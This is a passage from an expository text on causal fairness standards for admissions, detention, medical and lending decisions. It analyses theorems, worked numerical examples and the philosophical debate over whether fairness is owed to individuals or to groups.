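Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the lottery result holds beyond small examples. Their theorem covers path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, conditioned on a person's full profile. It assumes that there are finitely many profiles. It also assumes that a person's record could have been any record in the other group that has the same values for the characteristics the attribute does not affect along the unfair paths. Under these assumptions, any fair rule can use only those unaffected characteristics.

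When there are no such characteristics, the proof goes like this:

1. Find the profile with the best chance of admission, and call that chance p.
2. Fairness requires that people with this profile would also have had a chance of p, on average, in the other group.
3. Nobody's chance is above p, so the average can equal p only if every record these people might have had carries a chance of p. By assumption, this covers every record in the other group.
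4. Everyone else in the first group might also have had one of those records, so their chance must be p too.

In the worked case, high scorers in group 1 could not have scored low in group 0, so the assumption about records fails. A more general result in the paper's appendix covers such cases. It requires only that a chain of counterfactuals connects the profiles, as one does in the three steps above.

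If the college also records age, and race does not affect age, the theorem allows it to select by age, but it must still ignore test scores. Few people who object to racial bias would want students selected by age alone, and Nilforoshan and colleagues call the restriction "a largely unintended consequence of the mathematical formalism".

Declaring some paths fair does not necessarily permit more decision rules. The committee described earlier accepts the effect of race through preparation for college but rejects the effect that runs from educational opportunities directly to the test score. If it applies this standard to full profiles, it may have to ignore the score altogether, including the information it contains about preparation.

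### A simulated college and the constant-shift exception

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated such a college with 100,000 applicants, a third of them from a disadvantaged target group (A = 1), and places for half. Let O be opportunities, M preparation and T the test score:

O = 1 − A + U_O

M = O + U_M

T = 50 + 4O + 4M + OM + 7U_T

The background variables are independent and standard normal. Better-prepared students are more likely to graduate, but the college sees only race and test score. It values each admission at the applicant's chance of graduating, plus 0.25 if the applicant belongs to the target group.

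Each fairness standard that limits the effects of race can be written as linear equations in the admission chances, so linear programming can find the best rule that meets it. Counterfactual fairness permitted only a lottery that gave everyone a 50% chance of admission. Path-specific fairness for full profiles permitted only the same lottery when just the path through opportunities to the test counted as unfair. Other rules would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group than this lottery.

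The theorem has an important exception. If changing the attribute would shift everyone's score by the same constant, the college can use cutoffs that differ by that constant. On Ruth's test, for example, everyone scores one point higher with A = 1 than with A = 0. If the college requires a 5 from people with A = 1 and a 4 from people with A = 0, each person gets the same decision whichever value of A they have, so the rule satisfies even the stricter version of counterfactual fairness.

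The same reasoning works whenever a person's record determines what it would have been in the other group, as it does in models with additive errors. Each profile then has exactly one counterpart, and the college only has to treat the two alike.

In the simulation, the product OM in the last equation makes the effect of group membership vary between applicants. Without it, belonging to the target group would lower everyone's score by exactly 8 points through all paths, or 4 points through the unfair path alone. With it, the unfair path lowers the score of an applicant from the other group by 4 + M points, which averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 1.4. Scores in that group have a standard deviation of about 13, so the shift is nearly constant, but even this small variation leaves the lottery as the only permitted rule.

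Nilforoshan and colleagues expect exact shifts to be rare because race affects test scores in complex ways. They are surely right, but the change from permitting cutoffs to permitting only a lottery results as much from requiring exact equality as from requiring fairness to individuals. Suppose that being in group 1 instead of group 0 would lower 98% of scores by 8 points, 1% by 7 points and 1% by 9 points. If the cutoffs are 60 for group 0 and 52 for group 1, an applicant in group 0 with a score of 60 gets in, and would have had a 99% chance in group 1. If neighbouring scores are about equally common, nobody's chance would change by more than about one percentage point. The exact standard still rejects this rule, because the small variations connect each score to its neighbours and, through them, to every other score.

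Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extend the critique to standards that use no causal model. In a footnote, Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that its spirit also applies to approximate standards. The worked case only partly supports them. Suppose nobody's chance may differ by more than 5 percentage points from what it would have been in the other group. The rule with the most graduates then gives applicants these chances:

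| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Low scorers | 22.5% | 27.5% |

This rule is no longer a lottery, and it produces 269 graduates, up from 240 but still far below 320. Each percentage point of tolerance adds almost 6 graduates, at least while the tolerance is small.

### Conditioning on less

A college can avoid the lottery by requiring fairness within broader categories, such as regions, instead of within full profiles. In a second theorem for this case, Nilforoshan and colleagues compare rules by how decision-makers would rank them.

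The analysis covers decision-makers who assign a value to admitting each applicant. They must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and must rank applicants from the same group in the same order. They may disagree about how much weight to give to diversity. In the main example, decision-makers all value an applicant's chance of graduating and add a bonus λ of zero or more for members of the target group. One may set λ to 0 and another to 0.3.

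A rule is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another rule, within the same number of places, that all of these decision-makers prefer. In the worked case, the college could admit 200 high scorers and 20 low scorers from group 1, which is all of that group's high scorers, and 180 high scorers from group 0. It would then have 220 students from group 1, and 312 of all those admitted would graduate. Everyone who values graduates, and either values diversity or doesn't mind it, prefers this to the lottery.

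Only rules with a cutoff for each group can avoid being dominated. If a rule rejected one member of a group and admitted another member whom every decision-maker valued less, they would all prefer to swap the two.

The theorem is that, for almost every population, each rule that meets path-specific fairness has an alternative that strongly dominates it. "Almost every" is meant in the sense that a dart almost never hits the exact centre of a target. The theorem requires the conditioning set to have a finite number of values, at least two, and the values that decision-makers assign to vary continuously, without large numbers of ties.

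The proof works by counting what the college can adjust. Suppose the average total effect must be zero among urban applicants and also among rural applicants. With two groups, an efficient rule has two cutoffs. Because the college must fill all its places, setting one cutoff determines the other. The college can set the first so that the effect is zero among urban applicants, but it then has nothing left to adjust for rural applicants. The effect among them is zero only by coincidence, and a slight change in who applies would make it nonzero.

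This argument does not cover the requirement that the average effect over the whole population be zero, because the conditioning set then has only one value. In the worked case, group-specific rates meet that requirement and no rule dominates them. All 400 admitted students are high scorers, so no rule can produce more graduates, and group 1 has no more high scorers to admit.

Ties also matter, because the college can choose among applicants with the same chance of graduating without changing the number of graduates. Suppose half of each group lives in cities, where 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 score high, and the other half lives in rural areas, where 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 do. The college can admit all the high scorers in group 1, five sevenths of the urban high scorers in group 0 and three fifths of the rural ones. It then admits 50% of each group in the cities and 30%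 of each group in rural areas, and still gets 320 graduates, because the high scorers in group 0 all have the same chance of graduating wherever they live. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the role of ties and show, for a related standard, that when there are ties an efficient fair rule can survive small changes in the population.

The theorem also does not say how much worse a fair rule is. Take 250 applicants for each combination of group and region, with chances of graduating spread evenly over these ranges:

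| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 20% to 100% | 10% to 90% |
| Rural | 20% to 100% | 0% to 80% |

The best rule with no average total effect in either region produces about 306.4 graduates. If the college ignores the standard but still admits 200 people from each group, it can produce at most about 306.8. The fair rule is strongly dominated, but by less than half a graduate. With a full profile the loss can be enormous, as in the lottery, so the term "dominated" doesn't indicate how large the loss is.

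### What the dominance argument takes for granted

The theorem applies only if all the decision-makers rank applicants within a group in the same order, and they may reasonably disagree. In the simulation, an applicant with middling preparation has a 56% chance of graduating from some college if admitted and a 44% chance if rejected. For a very well-prepared applicant (M = 3), the chances are 95% and 92%. Someone who wants to admit the applicants most likely to graduate prefers the well-prepared applicant, while someone who wants admission to make the most difference prefers the one with middling preparation. The theorem covers a committee whose members all share one of these goals, but not a committee that includes both kinds of members.

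The argument also assumes that the college may set different cutoffs for different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions, although they may consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life. If the groups in the worked case are racial, the ruling excludes group-specific rates and the rule with 312 graduates. No rule that treats high scorers the same in both groups, and low scorers the same in both groups, dominates the lottery. Moving places from low scorers to high scorers adds two graduates for every group 1 student it removes. The lottery may still be a bad rule, but we can no longer object that every decision-maker would reject it.

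A deeper objection is that the decision-makers in the theorem value fairness only for its results. Each assigns a value to admitting an applicant with a given record, then adds up these values. Counterfactual fairness concerns how the chances of admission for different records are related, so a sum over individual admissions can't include it. The theorem therefore shows that people who value only graduates and diversity would drop the standard. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a person's chances to depend on their race may accept fewer graduates to avoid it, much as people accept that some guilty defendants go free so that trials are fair.

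But this reply does not justify treating fairness as an absolute constraint, which would require a college to give up any number of graduates to avoid the slightest violation. If fairness is one value among several, the college should decide how much fairness it would give up for 80 graduates, and allowing a violation of a few percentage points may be sensible.

### Knowing what would have happened

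The theorems may not cover rules based on inferred background variables, which designers usually use to build counterfactually fair predictors. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic worried in 2022 that such a predictor might treat an exceptional applicant with a severe disability as merely average. Silva replies with a predictor that is a positively weighted sum of the score a person would get with the disability and the score they would get without it. Suppose two applicants have the same actual score, only one has the disability, and the disability never raises anyone's score. The disabled applicant would have scored at least as high without it, and the other would have scored no higher with it, so the disabled applicant's prediction is at least as high as the other's.

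In the worked case, a college that knew how each applicant would score in either group could admit the 400 who would score high in both, 200 from each group. It would get 320 graduates and 200 students from group 1, the same as with group-specific rates, and no decision would change with an applicant's group. The only difference is that group-specific rates choose two thirds of the high scorers in group 0 at random, while this rule chooses the two thirds who would also have scored high in group 1. The lottery produces 80 fewer graduates because the college doesn't know which applicants would score high in both groups.

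The college can't get this knowledge from the group and score alone. Any estimate it computes from them is the same for all the high scorers in group 0, and drawing a background variable at random adds only noise. The theorem covers both methods because it allows rules that use the whole record and chance. To do better, the college would have to record more, such as which applicants had private coaching, if that explains the difference in scores.

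Silva also insists that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, not decisions. When places are limited, one applicant's result depends on the others, and Silva says the original definition was never meant to cover this case. A college can start with fair predictions, choose any measure of accuracy, and then consider other aims, such as admitting a minimum number of students from a particular background. Silva admits that the abstract of the original paper uses "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably.

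The lottery result holds for predictions as well as decisions, because the same proof works with a predicted grade in place of a chance of admission. In the worked case, a fair prediction based on group and score must be the same for every applicant. If the standard applies only to that prediction, the college may still use any of the three rules, so the standard gives applicants little protection.

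Another way to allow more rules is to require fair effects to be as large in the predictions as in the outcome. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim show that this requirement leads toward demographic parity if every path is unfair and toward predictive parity if every path is fair. Predictive parity requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of success in every group. If only some paths are fair, the predictor falls somewhere between the two.

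Suppose the path through the test score is fair in the worked case. Being in group 1 rather than group 0 lowers an applicant's average chance of graduating from 64% to 56%, entirely through the score. Predicting 0.8 for high scorers and 0.4 for low scorers has the same 8-point effect, so the prediction meets the standard while still using the test. But admitting by score alone has a 16-point effect on the chance of admission, because every place goes to a high scorer. If Plečko and Bareinboim's requirement applied to the decision too, the college would have to admit some low scorers or use group membership to offset part of the gap.

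### Choosing a rule by its consequences

Nilforoshan and colleagues would have the college drop the fairness constraint and choose the rule with the best expected consequences. If the college wants diversity, it should include diversity among those consequences and state how much it is worth. The college would still need causal reasoning to predict the effects of admitting applicants.

This approach is easiest to justify when people aren't competing for places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as an example. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, the clinic should test anyone whose risk is above 1 in 50. This rule is best for each patient and for patients as a whole. Forcing the clinic to ignore race, or everything that race affects, makes its risk estimates less accurate, so it tests some people who don't need a test and misses others who do. Corbett-Davies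 and colleagues argue that the potential harm grows as the rule has to ignore more information.

Admissions are harder because places are limited and people disagree about what the places are for. In the worked case, suppose the college values admitting an applicant at their chance of graduating, plus λ if they are in group 1. For any λ between 0 and 0.4, it prefers high scorers in group 1, then high scorers in group 0, then low scorers in group 1, so it admits the same numbers as it would using the group-specific rates. If λ is above 0.4, it prefers low scorers in group 1 to high scorers in group 0, and gives all 400 places to group 1.

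Few people who value diversity want that. The jump occurs because the formula gives the same bonus to the 400th student from group 1 as to the first, whereas someone who wants a mixed class would presumably care less about each additional one. A college could use a more realistic formula, but then the value of admitting one person would depend on who else gets in, and the proofs do not cover that case. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in practice to find out what people want and to estimate the effects of decisions.

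Silva raises a related worry about counterfactually fair predictions. A student who did badly on a test because of disadvantage may face the same disadvantage at college, so admission may leave them with debts and no degree. Silva suggests first screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, then ranking the remaining applicants by the fair one. The harm from failure depends partly on other policies, though, and Silva points out that institutions can change who bears it. A government could compensate banks that lend to people whose businesses face local prejudice, and a demanding university could make it easy for struggling students to transfer.

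Adding up consequences also leaves some complaints unanswered. With group-specific rates, the college turns down 100 high scorers in group 0. If nobody would score higher as a member of group 1, each of these applicants would have had a two-thirds chance of a place had they belonged to that group. The college can reply that its rule admits as many people from group 1 as a lottery would and produces 80 more graduates, but this doesn't address an applicant's objection to being treated differently because of their group.

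## Fairness in the outcomes that decisions cause

An applicant's group can affect whether a college admits them, and admission can affect the rest of their life. The standards discussed so far limit the effect of group on admission. An admissions rule can satisfy all of them and still leave one group further behind, because the same decision may help some people more than others.

Suppose a clinic can treat only 100 of its 200 patients, who are split evenly between two groups. Without treatment, 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would recover. Treatment raises a patient's chance of recovery by 40 percentage points in group 0 but only 10 in group 1, perhaps because patients in group 1 live too far away for follow-up visits.

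| Who gets treatment | Recovery, group 0 | Recovery, group 1 | Gap | Expected recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 90 |
| Half of each group, by lottery | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 115 |
| All of group 0 | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 130 |
| All of group 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 100 |

In the lottery, group membership has no effect on anyone's treatment, yet the gap in recovery grows from 10 to 25 points. The clinic can close the gap only by giving every course to group 1, which leads to 30 fewer recoveries than the maximum possible.

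Standards that take this into account use counterfactuals about the decision, either alongside or instead of counterfactuals about the attribute. Let Y¹ be the outcome a person would have with D = 1, and Y⁰ the outcome with D = 0. Superscripts mark the decision because subscripts already mark the attribute. Each person gets only one decision, so one of the two outcomes is always unobserved.

### Comparing people by what a decision would do to them

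Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use the example of a judge who detains people after their arrest (D = 1) or releases them (D = 0). The outcome Y is 1 if the person commits a new crime before the case ends. There are four types of people, and in this example each group has 500 members:

| Type | New crime if detained | New crime if released | Number in group 0 | Number in group 1 | Share the judge detains, either group |
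|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Preventable | No | Yes | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | Yes | No | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Safe | No | No | 150 | 200 | 20% |

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed a standard called counterfactual equalized odds, which uses only the outcome without the intervention:

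P(D=1 | Y⁰, A=0) = P(D=1 | Y⁰, A=1)

Among people who would commit a new crime if released, the judge must detain the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would not. This standard compares groups, so it requires knowing how many of the detained people would have offended if released, but not which ones. In group 0, 290 people would offend if the judge released everyone, and 100 people do offend after their release, so the judge detained the other 190, or 66%. In group 1, the judge detained 160 out of 260, or 62%, and so fails to meet the standard. To estimate the 290 from real records, an analyst has to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the risk of a new crime. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) describes how to adjust an existing predictor to meet this standard.

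Imai and Jiang's own standard, principal fairness, uses both outcomes:

P(D=1 | Y¹, Y⁰, A=0) = P(D=1 | Y¹, Y⁰, A=1)

The judge meets this standard because he or she detains each type at the same rate in both groups. The gap between 66% and 62% arises only because dangerous people make up a larger share of the potential offenders in group 0. If detention prevented every crime, the two standards would be equivalent.

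Principal fairness needs much more information, because even a perfect experiment can't show what the same person would do under both decisions. Imai and Jiang therefore assume monotonicity, which here means that detention never causes a crime. Their example breaks this assumption because it includes the backlash type. An analyst who knew exactly how many people in each group would offend under each decision, but wrongly assumed monotonicity, would calculate that the judge detains 29% of the safe people in group 0 and 25% in group 1, when the true figure is 20% in both.

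Imai and Jiang call principal fairness "fundamentally a group-level notion", and another of their examples shows how much it can differ from an individual standard. Suppose a characteristic Z takes values between 0 and 1, is unrelated to crime, and tends to be higher in group 1. A judge detains people in group 0 if Z is at least 0.4, and people in group 1 if Z is at least 0.8. The judge then detains 36% of people of every type in both groups, which satisfies principal fairness. But the 40% of people with Z between 0.4 and 0.8 would get the opposite decision if they belonged to the other group. A judge who used 0.4 for everyone would treat nobody differently because of their group, but would violate principal fairness by detaining 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0.

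Researchers can also use the standard to test a tool rather than a judge. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) measures the largest difference between groups within each type, both when the judge sees a computed risk score and when the judge does not, to see whether the score makes decisions fairer.

### Comparing people by their expected benefit

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, object that decision-makers never know anyone's type. They can only estimate how much a positive decision would help people with a given record, on average. When Y = 1 is a good outcome, this expected benefit is

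Δ = P(Y¹=1 | A, Z, M) − P(Y⁰=1 | A, Z, M)

Benefit fairness is a group criterion that requires the same decision rate for both groups at every level of Δ. It needs only average outcomes under each decision, which an experiment can provide.

In one example, a hospital has equal numbers of male and female cancer patients and can operate on half of all the patients. Severity M runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by M/3 for either sex. Men are more severely ill on average, with a mean M of 2/3 compared with 1/3 for women. Operating on everyone with M above 1/2 saves the most lives and satisfies benefit fairness. But it violates principal fairness, because among the patients whom surgery would save, 7/8 of the men and only 1/2 of the women receive it.

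Plečko and Bareinboim treat this as a reason to give up principal fairness, and working through their equations supports them. The hospital could operate on equal shares of the men and women whom surgery would save, by using cutoffs of about 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. But among patients who would survive anyway, it would then operate on about 52% of the men and 38% of the women, and principal fairness requires equal rates for every type. A hospital that knows only sex and severity can achieve that only by operating on half of each type, which saves no more lives than a lottery:

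| Rule | Men who get surgery | Women who get surgery | Men who survive | Women who survive | Lives saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fairness | 75% | 25% | 56% | 49% | 125 |
| Equal rates among patients whom surgery would save | 57% | 43% | 53% | 51% | 120 |
| Principal fairness | 50% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 83 |
| Benefit fairness with corrected severity | 50% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 116 |

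The last row applies if the clinicians consider the difference in severity unfair. They work out how ill each woman would have been as a man, assuming that women would keep their rank, and apply a single cutoff to the corrected benefits. This stronger standard, causal benefit fairness, depends on a counterfactual for each individual. In this example, women are less severely ill because regular screening catches their cancer earlier. The correction oddly compensates them for this advantage with extra operations, which leads to 9 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

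Plečko and Bareinboim also studied ventilators, using records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. Doctors put 10.6% of the patients on a ventilator. The rate was about 2.2 percentage points higher for men than for women, and 1.6 points of that gap were a direct effect of sex. Women were less likely than men to get a ventilator at every level of estimated benefit. A benefit-fair rule using the same number of ventilators cut the gap to 0.9 points and the direct effect to 0.1. The estimates assume that age, breathing rate, blood oxygen and a score for organ failure cover everything relevant that the doctors saw, which is doubtful in intensive care.

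Benefit fairness is a weak requirement, since Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a rule with the best possible average outcome can always satisfy it. At the clinic with 100 courses of treatment, no patient in group 0 has the same expected benefit as a patient in group 1, so every allocation satisfies benefit fairness, including the one that widens the gap to 50 points. The lottery also satisfies the other two standards, because it uses no information about the patients. Someone who objects to the gap has to constrain outcomes directly.

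### Policies that limit effects on outcomes

Nabi and Shpitser's method for training predictors limits the protected attribute's effect along unfair paths. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, they and Daniel Malinsky extend the method to decisions, including sequences of decisions. Their example is a child-abuse hotline, where a screener decides whether to send a caseworker and the authorities may later take the child away. Race should not directly affect the visit, and it should not affect the removal either directly or through the visit. Race may still have effects through mediators that the agency considers legitimate.

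The agency controls its visits but not what happens afterwards, so Nabi and her colleagues adjust only the statistical models of race and the mediators. They prove that in the resulting "fair world" the unfair effects on decisions and outcomes are zero, whatever rule the agency chooses and however outcomes respond to it. As with their predictors, the rule must average over the possible values of race and the mediators instead of using each family's own. The guarantee holds only in the fair world, and if race affects removals for reasons unrelated to the visit, no rule about visits can eliminate that effect.

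They tested the method on simulated data with 5,000 people and two successive decisions. Higher outcomes are better, and the decisions already in the data produced an average of 4.82:

| Way of finding the best policy | Without fairness limits | With fairness limits |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (values each option, starting from the last decision) | 7.22 | 6.10 |
| Value search (looks for the best rule within a restricted set) | 7.62 | 6.27 |

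The fair policies kept a little over half of the possible improvement. The method limited the unfair effect on the outcome to between −0.1 and 0.1, down from 1.9.

The COMPAS data (5,278 defendants) include no measure of how good an outcome is, so the analysis uses an invented one. Detaining someone counts as −1, releasing someone who does not reoffend as +1, and releasing someone who does as −θ. Under this measure, it is best to detain anyone whose risk of reoffending exceeds 2/(1 + θ), which is 67% for θ = 2 and 50% for θ = 3. For most values of θ, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in detention without closing it, because it still allowed race to have an effect through prior convictions. When θ was above 3, both the fair policy and the unrestricted one detained more than 28.9% of defendants, the share with high scores in the data, so the choice of θ might well matter more to a defendant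 than the fairness limits.

Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, limit how much anyone gains from their attribute. They choose an allocation z of some form of help, such as a subsidy, to maximise the total expected outcome, subject to

E[Y(a, z) | A=a, X=x] − E[Y(a′, z) | A=a, X=x] ≤ τ

for every person and every other value a′ of the attribute. The outcome depends on the whole allocation because helping one person can affect others. Like counterfactual fairness, the limit applies to each person's profile, so effects can still cancel among people with the same profile. It is one-sided, so that it never blocks help for someone who would have done even better with a different race. Computing it for a full profile requires the equations for everything the attribute affects. Kusner and colleagues therefore suggest using only characteristics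 that the attribute does not affect, which makes it possible, at least in principle, to estimate the limit by experiment.

The paper illustrates the idea with one housing subsidy and two equally qualified neighbours, one of whom belongs to a privileged racial group. If the privileged neighbour gets the subsidy, they later earn $100,000 and the other earns $10,000. If the other neighbour gets it, the privileged one earns $60,000 and the other $50,000. The total income is the same in both cases, but the paper concludes that only the second allocation meets a limit of τ = 0.

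This conclusion comes from comparing the neighbour who gets the subsidy with the one who doesn't. The formula instead keeps the allocation fixed and changes one person's race. If we use each neighbour as the other's counterfactual, the privileged one gains $50,000 from their race both with the subsidy ($100,000 against $50,000) and without it ($60,000 against $10,000), so neither allocation meets the limit. Giving the subsidy to the less privileged neighbour narrows the gap between the two people, which is a different goal from limiting how much a person gains from their race.

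The main experiment is a hypothetical program that funds calculus teachers at 25 of 345 New York City high schools to raise the share of students who take college entrance exams. Students can attend classes at nearby schools, so each teacher may help several schools. Without a limit, 23 of the 25 teachers went to majority-white schools. (In an earlier version, *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), which coded each school by its majority race, all 25 went to majority-white schools.) The limit is based on comparing each school with the same school if its students were all Black, all Hispanic or all white. Under the strictest limit shown, the teachers went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools, and as the limit loosened, more went to majority-white schools.

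### What a rejected person must do to be accepted

Another consequence of a rejection is the effort it takes to reverse it. Recourse means the steps that would get a rejected person accepted, such as earning more before applying again for a credit card. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) measures the effort required by the easiest action that would change the decision, taking into account how that action affects the person's other attributes. A higher income, for example, will probably also increase a person's savings.

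The proposed group-level standard requires the average cost among rejected people to be the same in every group. The individual-level standard requires each person's cost to be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute had been different. This counterfactual cost is calculated by abduction, action and prediction.

To show that the first doesn't imply the second, they use a version of the coin-toss model. A lender approves people with X = 1 and rejects people with X = 0. For people with A = 1, X equals a fair coin toss U, and for people with A = 0 it equals 1 − U:

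| U | Cost of recourse with A = 0 | Cost of recourse with A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (approved) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (approved) |

Every rejected person has to change X by 1, so the average change required is 1 in both groups. But none of them would have needed recourse if their protected attribute had been different.

The lender in this example also violates counterfactual fairness, but meeting that standard would not be enough to ensure fair outcomes. Suppose a person's income minus the cutoff for a credit card is U for people with A = 1 and 2U for people with A = 0, where U is a standard normal variable. Changing someone's attribute never moves them across the cutoff, so the decisions are counterfactually fair. But a rejected person with A = 0 is twice as far below the cutoff as they would have been with A = 1. Among rejected people, the average shortfall is 1.6 for those with A = 0 and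 0.8 for those with A = 1.

One remedy is to change the classifier, the program that makes the decision. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is fair to individuals if the classifier uses only variables that the attribute does not affect, provided the attribute also doesn't change which actions are open to people or what they cost. These results come from one of their simulations, in which characteristics affect one another linearly:

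| Inputs to the classifier | Accuracy | Gap between group averages | Largest gap for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the attribute | 89.5% | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| Only variables the attribute does not affect | 67.3% | 0.18 | 0 |
| The same, plus the true background variables | 89.5% | 0.77 | 0 |

The last row is an upper limit on accuracy, because a real designer would have to infer the background variables. The group gap in that row is probably due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that a classifier can be fair to individuals but unfair to groups. The simulation assigned the attribute independently of everything else, so if nobody's cost depends on it, the groups' average costs will converge as the sample grows. This sample had only 50 rejected people from each group.

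Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested a classifier that ignores sex, age and nationality on the standard dataset of adult incomes. The largest difference in average cost between groups was 33, between older American women and older women of other nationalities. For individuals, the average difference was 24 and the largest was 62, for an older non-American woman who would have to go from 25 to 92 hours of work a week, at a cost of 67. Had she been an older American man, she would have needed a professional degree instead, at a cost of 5.5. These costs treat an extra hour of work a week as about the same as an extra level of education, so the sizes of the gaps mean little, and it is more informative that the advice changes with sex and nationality.

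Changing the classifier can't always help. In the credit-card example, only approving everyone or rejecting everyone would equalise the costs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest changing society instead, with a subsidy of 1.5 for everyone with A = 0 whose U is below −0.75. The subsidy changes no decision, and under their equations it shrinks the gap between the average shortfalls from 0.80 to about 0.12.

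The subsidy does much less for fairness between individuals. With the subsidy, a person with A = 0 and U = −0.8 would be only 0.1 below the cutoff, whereas they would be 0.8 below it if they had A = 1. Someone slightly better off, with U = −0.7, gets nothing and remains 1.4 below the cutoff, whereas they would be 0.7 below it with A = 1. Paying every rejected person with A = 0 half of their shortfall would leave each of them as far below the cutoff as they would be with A = 1, and would therefore also remove the difference on average, for about 17% more money. But it would require knowing everyone's shortfall and paying many small sums.

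Recent work tries to achieve both individual and group fairness by changing the advice people receive instead of the classifier. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a program, rewarding it for recommendations with the desired properties. Group fairness requires that recommendations work equally often for each group and offer each a similar range of options. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar recommendations, and "hybrid" fairness combines the two. Ezzeddine and colleagues report that their method achieves fairness at both levels on three standard datasets while keeping the recommended changes small and realistic.

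"Individual" here has Dwork's meaning, a comparison between similar people, rather than the causal one. The lender in the coin-toss example could meet the hybrid standard by telling every rejected applicant to change X from 0 to 1. This advice would be the same for everyone and would always work, even though each rejected applicant would have been approved with the other value of the protected attribute.

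## Whether fairness is owed to individuals or to groups

A lender might treat two groups alike on average even if its decision on every applicant would be reversed had that applicant's protected attribute been different. Whether the lender has done anything wrong depends on whether it owes fairness to individuals or to groups.

### The individualist argument

Someone who thinks the lender has wronged its applicants can argue as follows:

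1. Discrimination is wrong because it wrongs particular people.
2. It wrongs a person if they lose something because of their race or sex.
3. A benefit to one person does not cancel a wrong to another.
4. An average effect of zero can combine losses for some people with equal gains for others.
5. So an average effect of zero does not show that nobody suffered a wrong.

Step 4 is arithmetic, and the college with two prejudiced readers is an example of it.

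Step 3 is also hard to deny. John Rawls made a similar point in 1971, when he objected that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. The US Supreme Court relied on the same idea in 1982, in *Connecticut v. Teal*. A state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test, which 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed. It then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that the final result was fair. The Court replied that the final result did not help the Black candidates who had failed the test.

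A woman whom the first reader rejects because of her sex can complain about that, whatever the second reader does to men. A defender of the college might reply that every applicant has a 50% chance before the coin toss, regardless of sex, but the toss only determines which prejudice an applicant faces.

Step 2 is the weakest. In the lottery where a different sex would have meant a different draw, some women who lose would have won as men. The same equations can describe the college with two readers. Yet few people would call the lottery discriminatory, because nobody rejected anyone for being a woman. So an effect on an individual doesn't seem to be enough to make a decision wrong, and the individualist must also appeal to the decision-maker's reasons.

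A person may be treated unfairly even if her protected attribute doesn't change the final decision. Suppose a reader throws away women's applications unread and rejects men who score below 5. A woman whose application would have scored 3 would have been rejected anyway, so her sex made no difference to the result. But she was surely entitled to have someone read her application. The individualist can account for this by measuring an earlier outcome, since her sex did affect whether anyone read it.

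Title VII, the US federal law on employment discrimination, takes a middle position on such cases. An employer is liable if race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the worker gets neither the job nor damages.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman avoids the problem in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) by arguing that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them. On this view, throwing away the application is wrong whatever the woman's score. But whether an act demeans someone depends partly on the history and status of their group, so a wrong to one person can depend on facts about a group.

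Someone who cares about groups can accept the argument's conclusion that averages miss some wrongs. To show that institutions owe fairness *only* to individuals, the individualist would have to strengthen step 1 to claim that nothing is unfair unless it wrongs a particular person.

### The case for the group level

Defenders of group-level fairness reject that stronger version. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in 1976 that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection should rule out laws that worsen the position of a subordinate group, even if those laws never mention race.

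Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) gives a well-known example of what she calls structural injustice. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat, can't afford another near her job, and faces homelessness when a landlord wants three months' rent in advance. Everyone she deals with is decent and obeys the law. Young thinks Sandy suffers an injustice because her social position leaves her vulnerable to the combined effect of many people's ordinary decisions. An auditor who examined any one landlord would find nothing wrong. The injustice still has a particular victim, Sandy, even though no one wronged her.

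Voting is a better example. If a state splits a minority's neighbourhoods among several districts, each resident still has one vote. Moving any one resident to another district would almost never change who wins, so the effect on each person is close to zero, but moving all of them together could decide the election. This is the reverse of the cancellation examples, where the effects on individuals are large and the average is zero. It also seems to me the best reason to think that individual effects can't capture everything, since even a complete list of them would leave out this combined effect.

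Defenders of group-level fairness also point out that most individual effects can't be verified, because even a perfect experiment only puts bounds on how many people are affected. A regulator therefore couldn't enforce a standard that depends on them. This is a good reason to audit group rates, but a person can still be wronged when nobody can prove it.

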